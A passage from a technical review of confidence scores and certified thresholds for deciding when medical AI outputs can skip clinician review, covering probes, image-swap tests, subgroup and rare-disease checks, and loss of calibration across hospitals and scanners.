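The certificate also covers only the average over accepted answers, and a gate tends to accept the easy ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted the types of question by how much harm an error could do, starting from a language model's draft, which they reviewed. On SLAKE, high-harm questions made up 14.9% of the total but only 5.3% of the answers BICR would accept at a 20% error rate. When errors on those questions counted nine times as much as errors on low-harm ones, the share of the weighted workload that the best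 possible threshold could accept fell by roughly half. GMAI-MMBench showed no such drop, because the models were most accurate on its high-harm questions.

Benchmark questions also don't resemble a hospital's workload. SLAKE includes questions about which organ or type of scan an image shows, which no hospital needs AI to answer, so 70% coverage on SLAKE doesn't mean that a gate could handle 70% of anyone's work. The certificate also no longer holds if the hospital's cases start to differ from the ones it labelled.

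### Medical models and clinical text

Khanmohammadi and colleagues left out medical models such as MedGemma. No one appears to have certified a threshold for a medical VLM's single-pass score on a hospital's own caseload yet.

In the closest result for MedGemma, Kontogeorgis and colleagues tried to build, for each chest X-ray study, a set of the model's reports that would contain at least one acceptable report 70% of the time. With radiologists' verdicts as the labels, the most reliable method needed an average of 8.6 of the ten available reports, which does not help a gate that has to accept or refer a single report.

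Text-only models have done better, though not from a single pass. The method in *Unanimously Wrong* samples eight answers to each exam question. If all eight agree, it looks up evidence against the answer and asks the model again. Wang and colleagues applied Learn-then-Test separately to the questions with unanimous answers. For HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model, this certified 41.0% of the unanimous answers at a 10% tolerance and 99.7% at 15%. Only 6.2% of those answers were wrong before thresholding, so there were few errors to screen out.

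Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, was a harder case, with 13.4% of its unanimous answers wrong. At a 15% tolerance, the method certified 55.3% of those answers, or about 32% of all questions, with an actual error rate of 9.0%. A single threshold for the whole question set certified nothing at any tolerance from 5% to 20%.

Grouping the questions also changed how well a single-pass score worked. The average log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.400 over all questions but 0.680 among the unanimous ones. Identifying the unanimous questions takes eight runs of the model. Without extra runs, a hospital could group cases by clinical finding, image type or answer type, and certify each group separately if it has enough labels for each.

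A single threshold can hide a high error rate in one part of the data, as Shrestha and Kim's drug-label results show. GPT-4.1 extracted 110,664 scored terms from 1,000 labels, and a second language model marked only 2.3% of them wrong. A threshold with a 3% tolerance therefore accepted every term, while no threshold could meet a 1% tolerance. But about a quarter of the terms from the sections on use in children were wrong, and they were accepted with the rest. A separate threshold for those sections, with a 5% tolerance, accepted none of their terms. On radiology reports, where 15% to 20% of the extracted terms were wrong, no threshold met a 5% tolerance for either model.

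A 5% tolerance is attainable for some narrower types of error. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) certifies limits on severe errors in the clinical action that follows from an image. It certified an overall limit of 5% for COVID-19 images and for skin lesions, but could not certify 1% in any of three settings. With its correction for multiple tests, certifying 1% would have required more severe cases than the datasets contain, even if there had been no errors.

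Hospitals will run into the same shortage with any rare, dangerous finding. To show with 95% confidence that a gate passes fewer than 5% of collapsed lungs as normal, a hospital needs to test it on at least 59 patients with a collapsed lung and find that it passes none of them. If 2% of the hospital's patients have a collapsed lung, specialists would have to read X-rays from about 2,950 patients to find 59. This assumes one finding and one threshold chosen in advance. Choosing among 100 candidate thresholds would raise the number of patients to about 7,450.

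## Checking what the score has learned and which errors it misses

A certified threshold doesn't show why high-scoring answers tend to be right, or which patients the remaining errors affect. For example, a score that depends only on how easy the question is can pass certification, even though it doesn't distinguish one patient's X-ray from another's. A hospital can check for such problems with a few tests on labelled cases before it accepts any output unread.

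### Comparing the probe with simpler predictors

Suppose a test set has 500 questions about which organ an image shows and 500 about disease, and the model answers 90% of the organ questions and 40% of the disease questions correctly. A score of 1 for every organ question and 0 for every disease question has an AUROC of 0.77, even though it can't separate right answers from wrong ones within either type. Accepting only the organ answers would keep selective risk at 10%, but the hospital could do that with a rule based on question type, without a probe.

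Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured this effect by training a logistic regression on the words of each question and the benchmark's category labels. It did not use the image, the answer or the hidden states. The table gives its AUROC next to the BICR probe's, with certified coverage at a 20% tolerance in brackets.

| Predictor | SLAKE | GMAI-MMBench | PATH-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR trained on everyday pictures | 0.695 (6.8%) | 0.627 (0.4%) | 0.589 (0%) |
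| Question text only | 0.786 (13.3%) | 0.688 (0%) | 0.782 (0%) |
| Question text plus the score of that BICR probe | 0.813 (29.2%) | 0.705 (0%) | 0.795 (1.0%) |
| BICR retrained on local labels | 0.835 (37.6%) | 0.723 (9.3%) | 0.831 (11.4%) |

The text classifier ranked answers better than the original probe on all three question sets, but the comparison is a little unfair because only the classifier had been trained on local labels. The retrained probe, which used the same labels, did better. Adding the retrained probe's score to the question text raised AUROC by 0.034 to 0.058, so the probe had learned something that isn't in the wording of the question.

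The retrained probe's advantage was larger in certified coverage than in AUROC. On GMAI-MMBench, combining the question text with the original probe's score came within 0.02 of the retrained probe's AUROC but had zero certified coverage. Question type can roughly separate answers that are likely to be right from those that are not, but it seems much less useful for identifying a group that is nearly always right.

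InternalInspector did worse on this test. On SLAKE, its original score combined with the question text had an AUROC of 0.805 and certified 24.1% of answers, while the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.776 and certified 18.4%. A hospital with that result would do better to keep the original probe and add the question text than to retrain.

Text features can also explain much of a probe's success on longer answers. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained a probe to predict whether a language model's worked solution to a hard maths problem would be correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the written solution, such as its number of sentences and how often it backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance to count only a lead of at least 0.05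 as evidence that the probe was using information from the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller than that.

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. ReDeEP is a leading detector that uses a language model's internal states to find statements unsupported by the documents the model was given. It is usually tested on RAGTruth, which mixes three tasks. Human annotators found hallucinations far more often in the data-to-text task, which asks the model to turn structured data into prose. Dubanowska and colleagues wrote a rule that labels every data-to-text response a hallucination and every other response sound. The rule had an AUROC of 0.712, compared with 0.733 and 0.746 for two versions of ReDeEP and 0.704 for SAPLMA, another detector.

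Separate results for each task show how little ReDeEP's overall figure meant. These are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

| Task | Responses with hallucinations | ReDeEP AUROC | Logistic probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | 86% | 0.395 | 0.656 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 | 0.690 |
| Summarisation | 46% | 0.577 | 0.638 |
| All three together | | 0.732 | 0.795 |

The logistic probe lost some of its apparent skill too, but it stayed above chance in every task.

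The same check works with findings in place of tasks. A hospital can ask the same question about every patient, such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", and compute the score's AUROC for correctness across patients. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) made a similar comparison with computer programs in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* They tested correctness scores on a programming language the scores had not been fitted on. The AUROC was 0.67 to 0.81 across all programs but only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs written for the same problem, because the scores had mostly identified hard problems.

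A probe that fails this test may still be useful for deciding which types of question to automate, but it shouldn't be used to decide which patients' outputs skip human review. Its overall error rate will also change if the mix of questions changes.

### Using a probe on new questions

A probe that relies on cues from its training set should fail when those cues disappear. Dubanowska and colleagues trained logistic probes on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.795 to 0.514. SAPLMA's fell from 0.749 to 0.552, and ReDeEP scored 0.516.

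Two studies from 2026 had better results, at least under some conditions. In the study by Campos and colleagues, a language model judged whether programs it had written were correct, and a probe on the model's hidden state predicted whether that judgement was right. The study compared the probe with the model's confidence in its judgement, taken from the token probabilities.

| Model | What changed | Probe before | Probe after | Model's confidence after |
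|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Programming language | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.643 |
| gpt-oss | Programming language | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | 0.639 | 0.516 | 0.669 |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | 0.829 | 0.478 | 0.598 |

The probes' AUROC fell by about 0.1 when the programming language changed, but they still did better than the model's own confidence. When the benchmark changed from algorithm puzzles to practical tasks using software libraries, or vice versa, they did about as well as chance.

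Restricting the probe to a small part of the hidden state helped in some cases. Campos and colleagues copied parts of the hidden state from one run into another and checked whether the answer changed. This way, they found six directions that controlled the model's yes/no judgement. A probe on those six directions kept an AUROC of 0.728 for Qwen3-Coder when the programming language changed. For gpt-oss, it did slightly worse than the ordinary probe.

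Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used an artificial memory task. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words, added some distracting text, and then asked for the action word that went with one of the nouns. Their probe predicted the right action word from the hidden state. The score was high when the probe and the model agreed and low when they disagreed:

$$c = \begin{cases} \;\;\,p_{\text{probe}} & \text{if the probe's answer matches the model's} \\ -p_{\text{probe}} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

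Here $p_{\text{probe}}$ is the probe's confidence in its own answer. Without retraining, this score's AUROC was on average 0.100 higher than that of the model's confidence when the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text or its amount changed. The score did better on all six models under each change, and on five of six when two things changed together.

Probes kept working after changes that left the task the same. The model still judged programs for the same set of problems, or looked up one pair in a list. Moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD, or from one coding benchmark to the other, changed the kind of question and probably the reasons the model got it wrong. For a hospital, new wording for the same chest X-ray finding is likely to be a milder change than a new finding, although neither study used medical images.

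The score in *Legible Failures* also differs from the probes discussed so far because it compares the probe's answer with the model's. The probe's confidence on its own was no better than the model's (a difference of 0.003). A medical version would use a probe to predict pneumothorax from the model's hidden state and refer the case if the model's answer disagreed. This would require a separate probe for each finding and would miss any error that the probe and the model share.

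### Replacing the image

If answers that don't depend on the image are less reliable than the rest, their confidence scores should be lower. To test whether they are, a hospital first has to find out which answers depend on the image.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues first replaced every image with a black one. The five models then got wrong 60.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. On SLAKE, this share was 79.5% for open-ended questions and 54.2% for questions with a short list of possible answers, where guessing works better. On GMAI-MMBench, accuracy fell to 26.0%, close to the 23.8% expected from guessing. So the models use the images for a large share of their answers.

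They then took 5,000 GMAI-MMBench questions and replaced each medical image with three unrelated everyday photographs in turn. If the text of the answer stayed exactly the same all three times, they classed it as unaffected by the image. For each confidence score, they calculated how much lower its average was on these answers:

$$\Delta = \bar{c}_{\text{changed}} - \bar{c}_{\text{unchanged}}$$

The unchanged answers were 1.71 percentage points less accurate than the others, so a well-calibrated score should have a $\Delta$ of about 1.71.

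| Confidence score | $\Delta$, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| P(True) | 1.36 |
| InternalInspector, retrained | −0.37 |
| BICR | −0.72 |
| CCPS | −0.78 |
| BICR, retrained | −1.40 |
| InternalInspector | −2.02 |
| SAPLMA | −2.04 |
| Mean token entropy | −3.39 |
| Average token probability | −5.58 |

P(True), which needs a second query, was the only score that was lower on answers that the image had not affected. The trained probes were not lower on these answers before or after retraining, and SAPLMA, InternalInspector and both token-based scores were clearly higher.

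BICR's failure is the surprising one, because Khanmohammadi and colleagues designed it to give lower scores when the image is missing. It likely failed because it learned to tell a real image from a black one, and in normal use there is always a real image, whether or not the answer depends on it.

This result deserves limited weight. The accuracy gap is only 1.71 points, so a gate that ignored it would lose little on this benchmark. The averages cover four models and exclude the fifth, Gemma, because it had only five unchanged answers. With Gemma included, P(True) fails the test too. The test was uninformative on SLAKE, because only 2.5% of answers stayed the same and those were more accurate than the rest.

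Everyday photographs are also a poor substitute for X-rays because a model may detect that the image is not an X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Gemma-4-26B answered most questions about a photograph of a cat by stating that there was no chest to assess. Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem. The study tested eight systems with two such swaps, one using an X-ray with the same label for the finding and the other using an X-ray with the opposite label. If a model bases its answer on the finding in the image, the answer should stay the same after the first swap and reverse after the second.

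The smaller MedGemma model changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the label reversed and 23.9% when it stayed the same. The difference is 29.6 points, on a scale where perfect use of the image would score 100 and ignoring it would score 0. So the model responded to the finding, but it kept 46.5% of its correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong. LLaVA-Med scored 0 because it answered "yes" to every question.

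The study also blacked out the region of the X-ray that radiologists had marked as showing the finding, to test whether answers depended on it. Confidence was no higher for correct answers that depended on that region than for those that didn't. A gate using such a score would accept a lucky guess as readily as an answer based on the finding.

A hospital can run the opposite-label swap on its labelled cases, one finding at a time, and compare the scores of answers that change with those of answers that don't. The extra runs are needed only for testing. If answers about a finding rarely change when the label does, the hospital should not use the gate for that finding, even if accuracy on it is high.

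The labelled cases must also include enough patients without the finding. On a set of X-rays where every finding asked about was present, a version of MedGemma with no access to images got 91.8% right, mostly by answering "yes".

### Checking each disease separately

The intensive-care study by Lechuga López and colleagues shows that a good average can hide failures on individual diseases. Its main model, MedFuse, combines a chest X-ray with measurements from the patient's record and predicts a probability for each of the 25 conditions. Its uncertainty score, the entropy of the predicted probability, also comes from a single run, although MedFuse is not a VLM. Entropy is highest when the probability is 0.5.

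They removed the most uncertain cases step by step, computed the AUROC on the remaining cases at each step, and averaged the results. This average, the selective AUROC, should be higher than the ordinary AUROC if the uncertain cases are the ones the model ranks badly.

| Version of MedFuse | AUROC, all cases | Selective AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.1% |
| With temperature scaling | 0.739 | 0.705 | 2.0% |
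| With rare positives up-weighted in training | 0.742 | 0.764 | 4.9% |

Deferring uncertain cases made the original model worse at ranking the patients who remained. Four other models in the study had the same problem, including one that used only X-rays and one that used only patient records. Temperature scaling, which keeps yes/no predictions in the same order, made no difference.

This can happen even when the ECE is excellent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a condition. The model gives 800 patients a probability of 5%, and 40 of them have it. It gives the other 200 a probability of 30%, and 60 of them have it. Every probability matches the observed frequency, so the ECE is zero. Since no probability reaches 50%, the model answers "no" for everyone, and 10% of its answers are wrong.

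Referring the 200 uncertain patients lowers selective risk to 5%, which makes the gate look effective. However, all 40 errors among the accepted patients are missed diagnoses, and none of the accepted patients received a correct "yes". The AUROC falls from 0.72 to 0.50 because every accepted patient has the same predicted probability.

The average doesn't show this because the model is overconfident on one group of patients and underconfident on the other. Among the 100 patients with the condition, the model is 80% confident on average but always wrong, so it is overconfident by 80 points. Among the 900 without the condition, it is about 91% confident on average and always right, so it is underconfident by about 9 points. The two gaps cancel exactly because the second group is nine times as large.

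Lechuga López and colleagues found gaps of this kind throughout their data. MedFuse's lowest ECE for any condition was 0.7%, for "other upper respiratory disease", but the gap among patients who had that condition was 92%. Conditions with a larger gap among affected patients tended to have a lower selective AUROC in all three of the combined models they tested.

The example shows that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can produce gaps like these, though Lechuga López and colleagues describe them as severe miscalibration. For a rare condition that is hard to detect, even a well-calibrated model will usually be confident that an affected patient is healthy. The fall in selective AUROC also doesn't prove that the error rate among accepted cases rose, since that rate halved in the example.

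Up-weighting makes errors on patients with a rare condition count for more in training, so the model gives higher probabilities for that condition. More of the affected patients can get a confident "yes", but the model also overstates the risk for many healthy patients, which is probably why the ECE rose. The improvement was uneven across conditions and rarely statistically significant. Up-weighting also requires retraining the model that makes the diagnosis, which a hospital using someone else's VLM may be unable to do.

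Deferral can work on a different task, grading diabetic eye disease from retinal images. The system in *CalibCause* (2026) was right 86.5% of the time overall and 92.3% of the time on the 80% of images with the highest confidence. Referring the other 20% therefore caught just over half of the errors. These figures combine all grades of disease, so they don't show whether the remaining errors were mild or sight-threatening.

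For each finding, a hospital should therefore count the patients who have it but whose AI output was accepted without review, then calculate the share of these patients whom the AI called normal. If the share is too high, the hospital can require a lower predicted probability of that finding before accepting a "no", or refer every output about it for review.

### Checking each group of patients

In the brain-scan study by Sabbaghziarani and colleagues, confidence and correctness were linked in opposite directions for glioma patients and healthy volunteers. The study tested only stated confidence, so it doesn't show how an internal score would have done on the same scans.

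Part of the cause applies to any score, though, whether it comes from the text or the hidden states. Where nobody has a tumour, every "yes" is an error, so a score that tends to be higher for "yes" will be higher for errors.

The share of wrong "yes" answers depends on how common the disease is, $\pi$, as well as on the model's sensitivity and specificity:

$$\text{error rate of "yes"} = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}{\pi\,\text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})}$$

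Gemma-4-12B had a sensitivity of 0.616 and a specificity of 0.702 on the glioma patients' scans, 70% of which showed a tumour or related change. With that share of abnormal scans, 17% of its "yes" answers are wrong. If only 10% of scans were abnormal, 81% of the same model's "yes" answers would be wrong. One hospital can easily have both groups of patients, with the higher rate in a cancer clinic and the lower rate among people scanned for headaches.

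Disease may not explain the whole reversal, because the skull had also been removed from the glioma images but not from the volunteers' images. The calculation above avoids this problem because it uses only the glioma patients.

Testing only on healthy people would be especially misleading. InternVL2.5-8B met a 5% error limit on the volunteers without deferring any scans, because it rarely reported a tumour. But it found only 42% of the abnormal scans from glioma patients.

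Deferring uncertain cases can also affect groups defined by sex, age or ethnicity differently. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that deferral can widen the accuracy gap between groups even when it improves overall accuracy. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups that are under-represented in the data, and that deferral can lower accuracy for the group whose accuracy is already lowest.

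The gate from the first section's example accepted 800 of 1,000 outputs, with 40 errors among them. Suppose the patients come from two groups as follows:

| Group | Patients | Error rate before the gate | Accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 8.9% | 750 | 4% |
| Smaller | 100 | 20% | 50 | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 10% | 800 | 5% |

The gate halves the overall error rate but does not improve accuracy in the smaller group. Half the patients in that group also have to wait for a clinician, compared with a sixth of the others.

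There appears to be no direct evidence on how often this happens with a medical VLM's internal scores. The closest studies compare how diagnostic models perform across patient groups. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models, using one decision threshold for all patients. The table shows how many models had a statistically significant difference between groups.

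| Groups compared by | False positive rate | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 117 | 70 | 40 |
| Sex | 106 | 54 | 28 |
| Age | 117 | 69 | 101 |
| Insurance | 117 | 27 | 65 |

A similar AUROC in men and women therefore doesn't show that a shared threshold works equally well for both. In its skin and retinal images, the study found no significant differences in AUROC by skin type, race or ethnicity. But a difference had to reach roughly 0.07 to 0.10 to be significant, so the study could have missed smaller ones.

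The patient group with the lowest AUROC also varies between datasets. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AUROC on CheXpert was 0.597 for patients under 40 and 0.746 for the oldest group. On ChestX-ray14, it was 0.851 for patients under 40 and 0.612 for the oldest group. A hospital therefore can't rely on published results to know which of its own patient groups will have the worst results.

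Some of the worst-served groups don't match any single category. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for such groups automatically and found that a model was 89% accurate for men with a high body mass index but detected only 10% (±10 points) of the positive cases among them. Accuracy was high because most of these men didn't have the condition.

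Any such check can miss errors in small groups. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) divided 9,241 chest X-rays into pockets of similar cases. One model's average calibration gap was close to zero (0.05) across all the images but 5.0 on the same scale in a pocket of 388. Another pocket, with 133 images, was too small to test.

With a 5% tolerance and one preset threshold, the minimum of 59 error-free accepted cases applies to each group separately. If a hospital can't collect that many for a group, it should treat the group as untested and have a clinician keep reviewing its cases.

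### Errors with high confidence

Some errors get past every threshold that would be worth using. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, and let $F_{\text{right}}(t)$ and $F_{\text{wrong}}(t)$ be the shares of right and wrong answers that score at least $t$. Selective risk stays within a tolerance $\tau$ only if:

$$\frac{F_{\text{wrong}}(t)}{F_{\text{right}}(t)} \le \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}$$

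At a 5% tolerance, the ratio can be at most 0.47 for a model that is right 90% of the time and 0.08 for one that is right 60% of the time. If the gate accepts half of the second model's right answers, it can accept at most about 4% of its wrong ones.

Raising the threshold helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. When errors have the same scores as the best correct answers, recalibration doesn't help, and a stricter threshold removes both kinds of answer without changing their ratio.

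*HalluCXR* reports an extreme case in which Qwen2-VL stated 100% confidence in 89% of its responses on chest X-rays. Of those responses, 73.6% contained hallucinations, and raising the confidence threshold could not catch them because 100% is already the maximum.

Internal scores can have a milder form of the same problem. Subhnil and colleagues sorted the wrong maths solutions by having the model continue each one many times from different points. In some, the model could still have reached a correct answer until a single step ruined the solution. In others, it could still have reached one throughout. With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe on the larger model accepted 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step and 47% of those that stayed recoverable.

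The probe was nevertheless well calibrated overall, because wrong solutions were a minority of the cases. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states reversed the order, giving lower scores to solutions ruined by one step. So the hidden states contained information about these errors that the first probe didn't use. The probes differed in their labels and in several other ways, so it is unclear what caused the change.

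Small tumours may be the closest medical equivalent. In the brain-scan study, the models detected only 3% to 46% of the smallest lesions, but their average stated confidence hardly changed with lesion size. For Qwen3.6-27B, sensitivity nearly doubled from the smallest to the largest lesions, while average confidence rose only from 0.95 to 0.96. That confidence score would give a clinician almost no warning on the scans where the model was most likely to miss a lesion.

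A hospital can look for its own confident errors by having specialists review every wrong answer that scored above the proposed threshold. If many involve the same finding, lesion size or type of patient, a fixed rule can refer those cases to human review, whatever their score. Errors with no such pattern need a check that doesn't depend on the score, such as a separate image classifier or a person reading the image.

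## Using the threshold at another hospital or on another scanner

A certified threshold applies only to cases drawn the same way as those the hospital labelled. If a second hospital reuses it, the result depends on how accurate the model is there and how well the confidence score still separates right outputs from wrong ones.

Suppose a gate accepts 95% of a model's correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. If the model's accuracy is $a$, then:

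$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{0.40\,(1-a)}{0.95\,a + 0.40\,(1-a)}$$

| Situation | Model accuracy | Wrong outputs accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 90% | 40% | 89.5% | 4.5% |
| New hospital, same ranking | 75% | 40% | 81.3% | 12.3% |
| New hospital, worse ranking | 75% | 60% | 86.3% | 17.4% |

A drop in accuracy alone raises selective risk to 12.3% because there are more errors to catch, even though the score ranks outputs as well as it did before. To return to 5%, the gate would have to accept at most 15% of the wrong outputs while still accepting 95% of the right ones.

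If the ranking also gets worse, selective risk reaches 17.4%, but coverage is only about three points below its original level. A hospital that tracked only how many cases went to review would have little reason to suspect that the error rate among accepted outputs had almost quadrupled.

### What changes between hospitals

Hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients, how common each disease is and how they label cases. These differences usually occur together but have different effects.

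| Change | Ranking | Calibration | Fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image acquisition (maker, protocol, stain, software) | Can hold or collapse | Often breaks | Can accept too much or refer too much |
| Patient mix | Shifts with the share of hard cases | Breaks if one score means different accuracy in different patients | Selective risk moves toward that of the commoner group |
| Disease frequency | Same for the disease, but can change for correctness | Shifts by a predictable amount if nothing else changes | "Yes" answers become less reliable as the disease gets rarer |
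| Labelling practice | Measured ranking changes with identical outputs | Measured calibration changes too | Measured risk changes, whatever happens to patients |

A different scanner or tissue stain changes the pixels for the same anatomy, which can change the model's scores. Suppose a new X-ray machine lowers every log-odds score for edema (fluid in the lungs) by 2. An X-ray with edema that would have scored 1 above the threshold now scores 1 below it. The answer changes from a correct "yes" to a wrong "no", but its distance from the threshold is still 1, so a gate that uses this distance as confidence would treat the wrong answer the same way as the correct one. The AUROC for edema stays the same because every score moved by the same amount.

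Software between the scanner and the model can also make the model fail on a new scanner. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) describes a fault in the study's own cropping code, which missed the liver in 115 of 460 MRI examinations. On two of the three scanners, 74 of the 93 affected examinations came from patients with cirrhosis, but on the third, none of the 22 did. A model trained on the first two scanners could learn that an empty crop meant cirrhosis, and its AUROC for cirrhosis on the third was 0.171, far worse than guessing. Training on data from all three scanners hid the fault, because the AUROC on the third scanner was then 0.726.

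A score that is calibrated at one hospital can be miscalibrated at another with a different mix of patients. Suppose outputs with a score of 0.95 are right 99% of the time for outpatients and 91% of the time for intensive-care patients. If half of these outputs concern each group, 95% are right, which matches the score. At a hospital where nine in ten concern intensive-care patients, 8.2% are wrong instead of the 5% the score implies.

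A change in disease frequency alone leaves the AUROC for the disease unchanged, because that measure compares patients who have it with patients who don't. It can change how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, as it did in the brain-scan study. It also changes what a probability should be. If the disease looks the same at both hospitals and its frequency goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the corrected probability $p'$ follows from:

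$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

When a condition's frequency falls from 20% to 2%, a probability of 0.90 becomes 0.42. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a thyroid cancer system's calls would be right at different rates of malignancy. If 70% of nodules were malignant, 94.75% of its "malignant" calls would be right, but if 5% were, only 29.28% would be. The accuracy of its "benign" calls would change little, rising from 97.93% to 99.95%.

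Labelling practice can make a model look better or worse without any change in its outputs. The CheXpert collection marks some findings as uncertain. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, counted those findings as present when they trained their classifiers, while *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) counts them as absent. In the first section's example, the gate accepted 800 outputs, of which 40 were wrong. If another 24 were "yes" answers about uncertain findings, counting those findings as absent instead of present would raise the measured selective risk from 5% to 8%.

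Labelling can change how common a disease appears to be. *Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined six findings in three public collections. Their frequencies ranged from 19% to 97% in MIMIC-CXR and were under 10% in the other two. MIMIC-CXR has sicker patients, but its labelling program also leaves many findings blank or uncertain. Removing those cut one model's usable judgments from 18,547 to 3,912 and left the findings that a radiologist had a reason to mention.

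### Two classifiers at three sites

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) examines how thresholds set at one hospital perform at others. The study trained two image classifiers, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, and used NIH data to set the thresholds. It tested the classifiers on 25,554 X-rays from that hospital, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi, which it treated as one site. Each pairing of an X-ray with a finding counted as one decision, giving 303,768 decisions per model.

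| Measure | Model | At NIH | At the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, eight findings, Stanford | DenseNet | 0.857 | 0.824 |
| AUROC, eight findings, Stanford | ViT | 0.844 | 0.803 |
| AUROC, ten findings, Hanoi | DenseNet | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| AUROC, ten findings, Hanoi | ViT | 0.817 | 0.886 |
| Sensitivity for edema, Stanford | DenseNet | 0.424 | 0.008 |
| Sensitivity for enlarged heart, Stanford | DenseNet | 0.409 | 0.136 |
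| Sensitivity for partly collapsed lung tissue, Stanford | ViT | 0.495 | 0.700 |
| Sensitivity for fibrosis, Hanoi | ViT | 0.202 | 0.447 |

The models' ranking accuracy mostly carried over to the other hospitals. It improved in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists agreed on the labels there, while a program had extracted the NIH labels from reports. The thresholds transferred much less well. DenseNet detected only one of the 121 Stanford X-rays with edema, and ViT detected none, although DenseNet still ranked edema with an AUROC of 0.83. A threshold set on Stanford cases could have detected many of the missed cases.

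The study then tested whether confidence could identify the errors. It measured confidence as the distance from the threshold on the log-odds scale (see the section on confidence signals). This took two passes, because the study averaged the model's outputs for each X-ray and its mirror image. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending on the model and site. The distance separated right from wrong reports with an AUROC of only about 0.61 to 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of the reports lowered the share that were wrong by 6 to 14 percentage points at every site. For DenseNet in Hanoi, the share fell from 56.6% to 42.1%. Confidence could therefore help decide which cases a radiologist reads first, but it is far too weak to justify leaving cases unread.

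Confidence did better on findings the models called absent, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.84 for DenseNet. Those figures pool all the findings, so they don't show how well confidence would have worked for edema.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested saliency maps, which colour the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Many developers offer them as a safeguard, on the theory that a reader will notice if the model relied on the wrong area. The study measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest:

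$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total weight inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest occupies}}$$

A map spread evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1. The study fitted an error detector on NIH cases, using the distance from the threshold and the agreement between the model's outputs on the original and mirrored images. Adding $E$ changed the AUROC for detecting DenseNet's wrong reports by +0.002 at NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. For ViT, no change was larger than 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site.

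The maps made the detector worse in Hanoi because their relation to correctness had reversed. At NIH, DenseNet's reports were slightly more often wrong when the map concentrated on the chest, so the detector learned to give those reports lower confidence. In Hanoi, such reports were more often right. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings, since $E$ was close to useless within most single findings at both sites. Refitting the detector on local labels corrected the sign of $E$ but didn't clearly improve results for reported findings. For missed findings, it helped in some cases, by 0.024 to 0.052.

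There is also a more basic reason to expect little from these maps. In a network like DenseNet, the map $M$ for a finding is a rearrangement of the score $z$ itself:

$$\sum_{u,v} M(u,v) = HW\,(z-b)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are positions on an $H \times W$ grid, and $b$ is a constant. A confident false report has a high $z$, so the map shows a lot of weight, and most of it lies in the chest, as it would for a real finding.

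Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialUQ*, found a similar problem with a different score, which compares the prediction for a whole X-ray with the average prediction for five crops and so takes six passes. The score's rank correlation with the size of the model's error was 0.523 on NIH images and 0.027 on VinBigData images, which come from the same Vietnamese collection as the Hanoi X-rays. An extra signal can therefore lose its value at a new hospital, or count in the wrong direction.

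### Other scanners, stains and hospitals

Most other studies measured accuracy, calibration or a fixed threshold. Few tested whether confidence still ranked right outputs above wrong ones.

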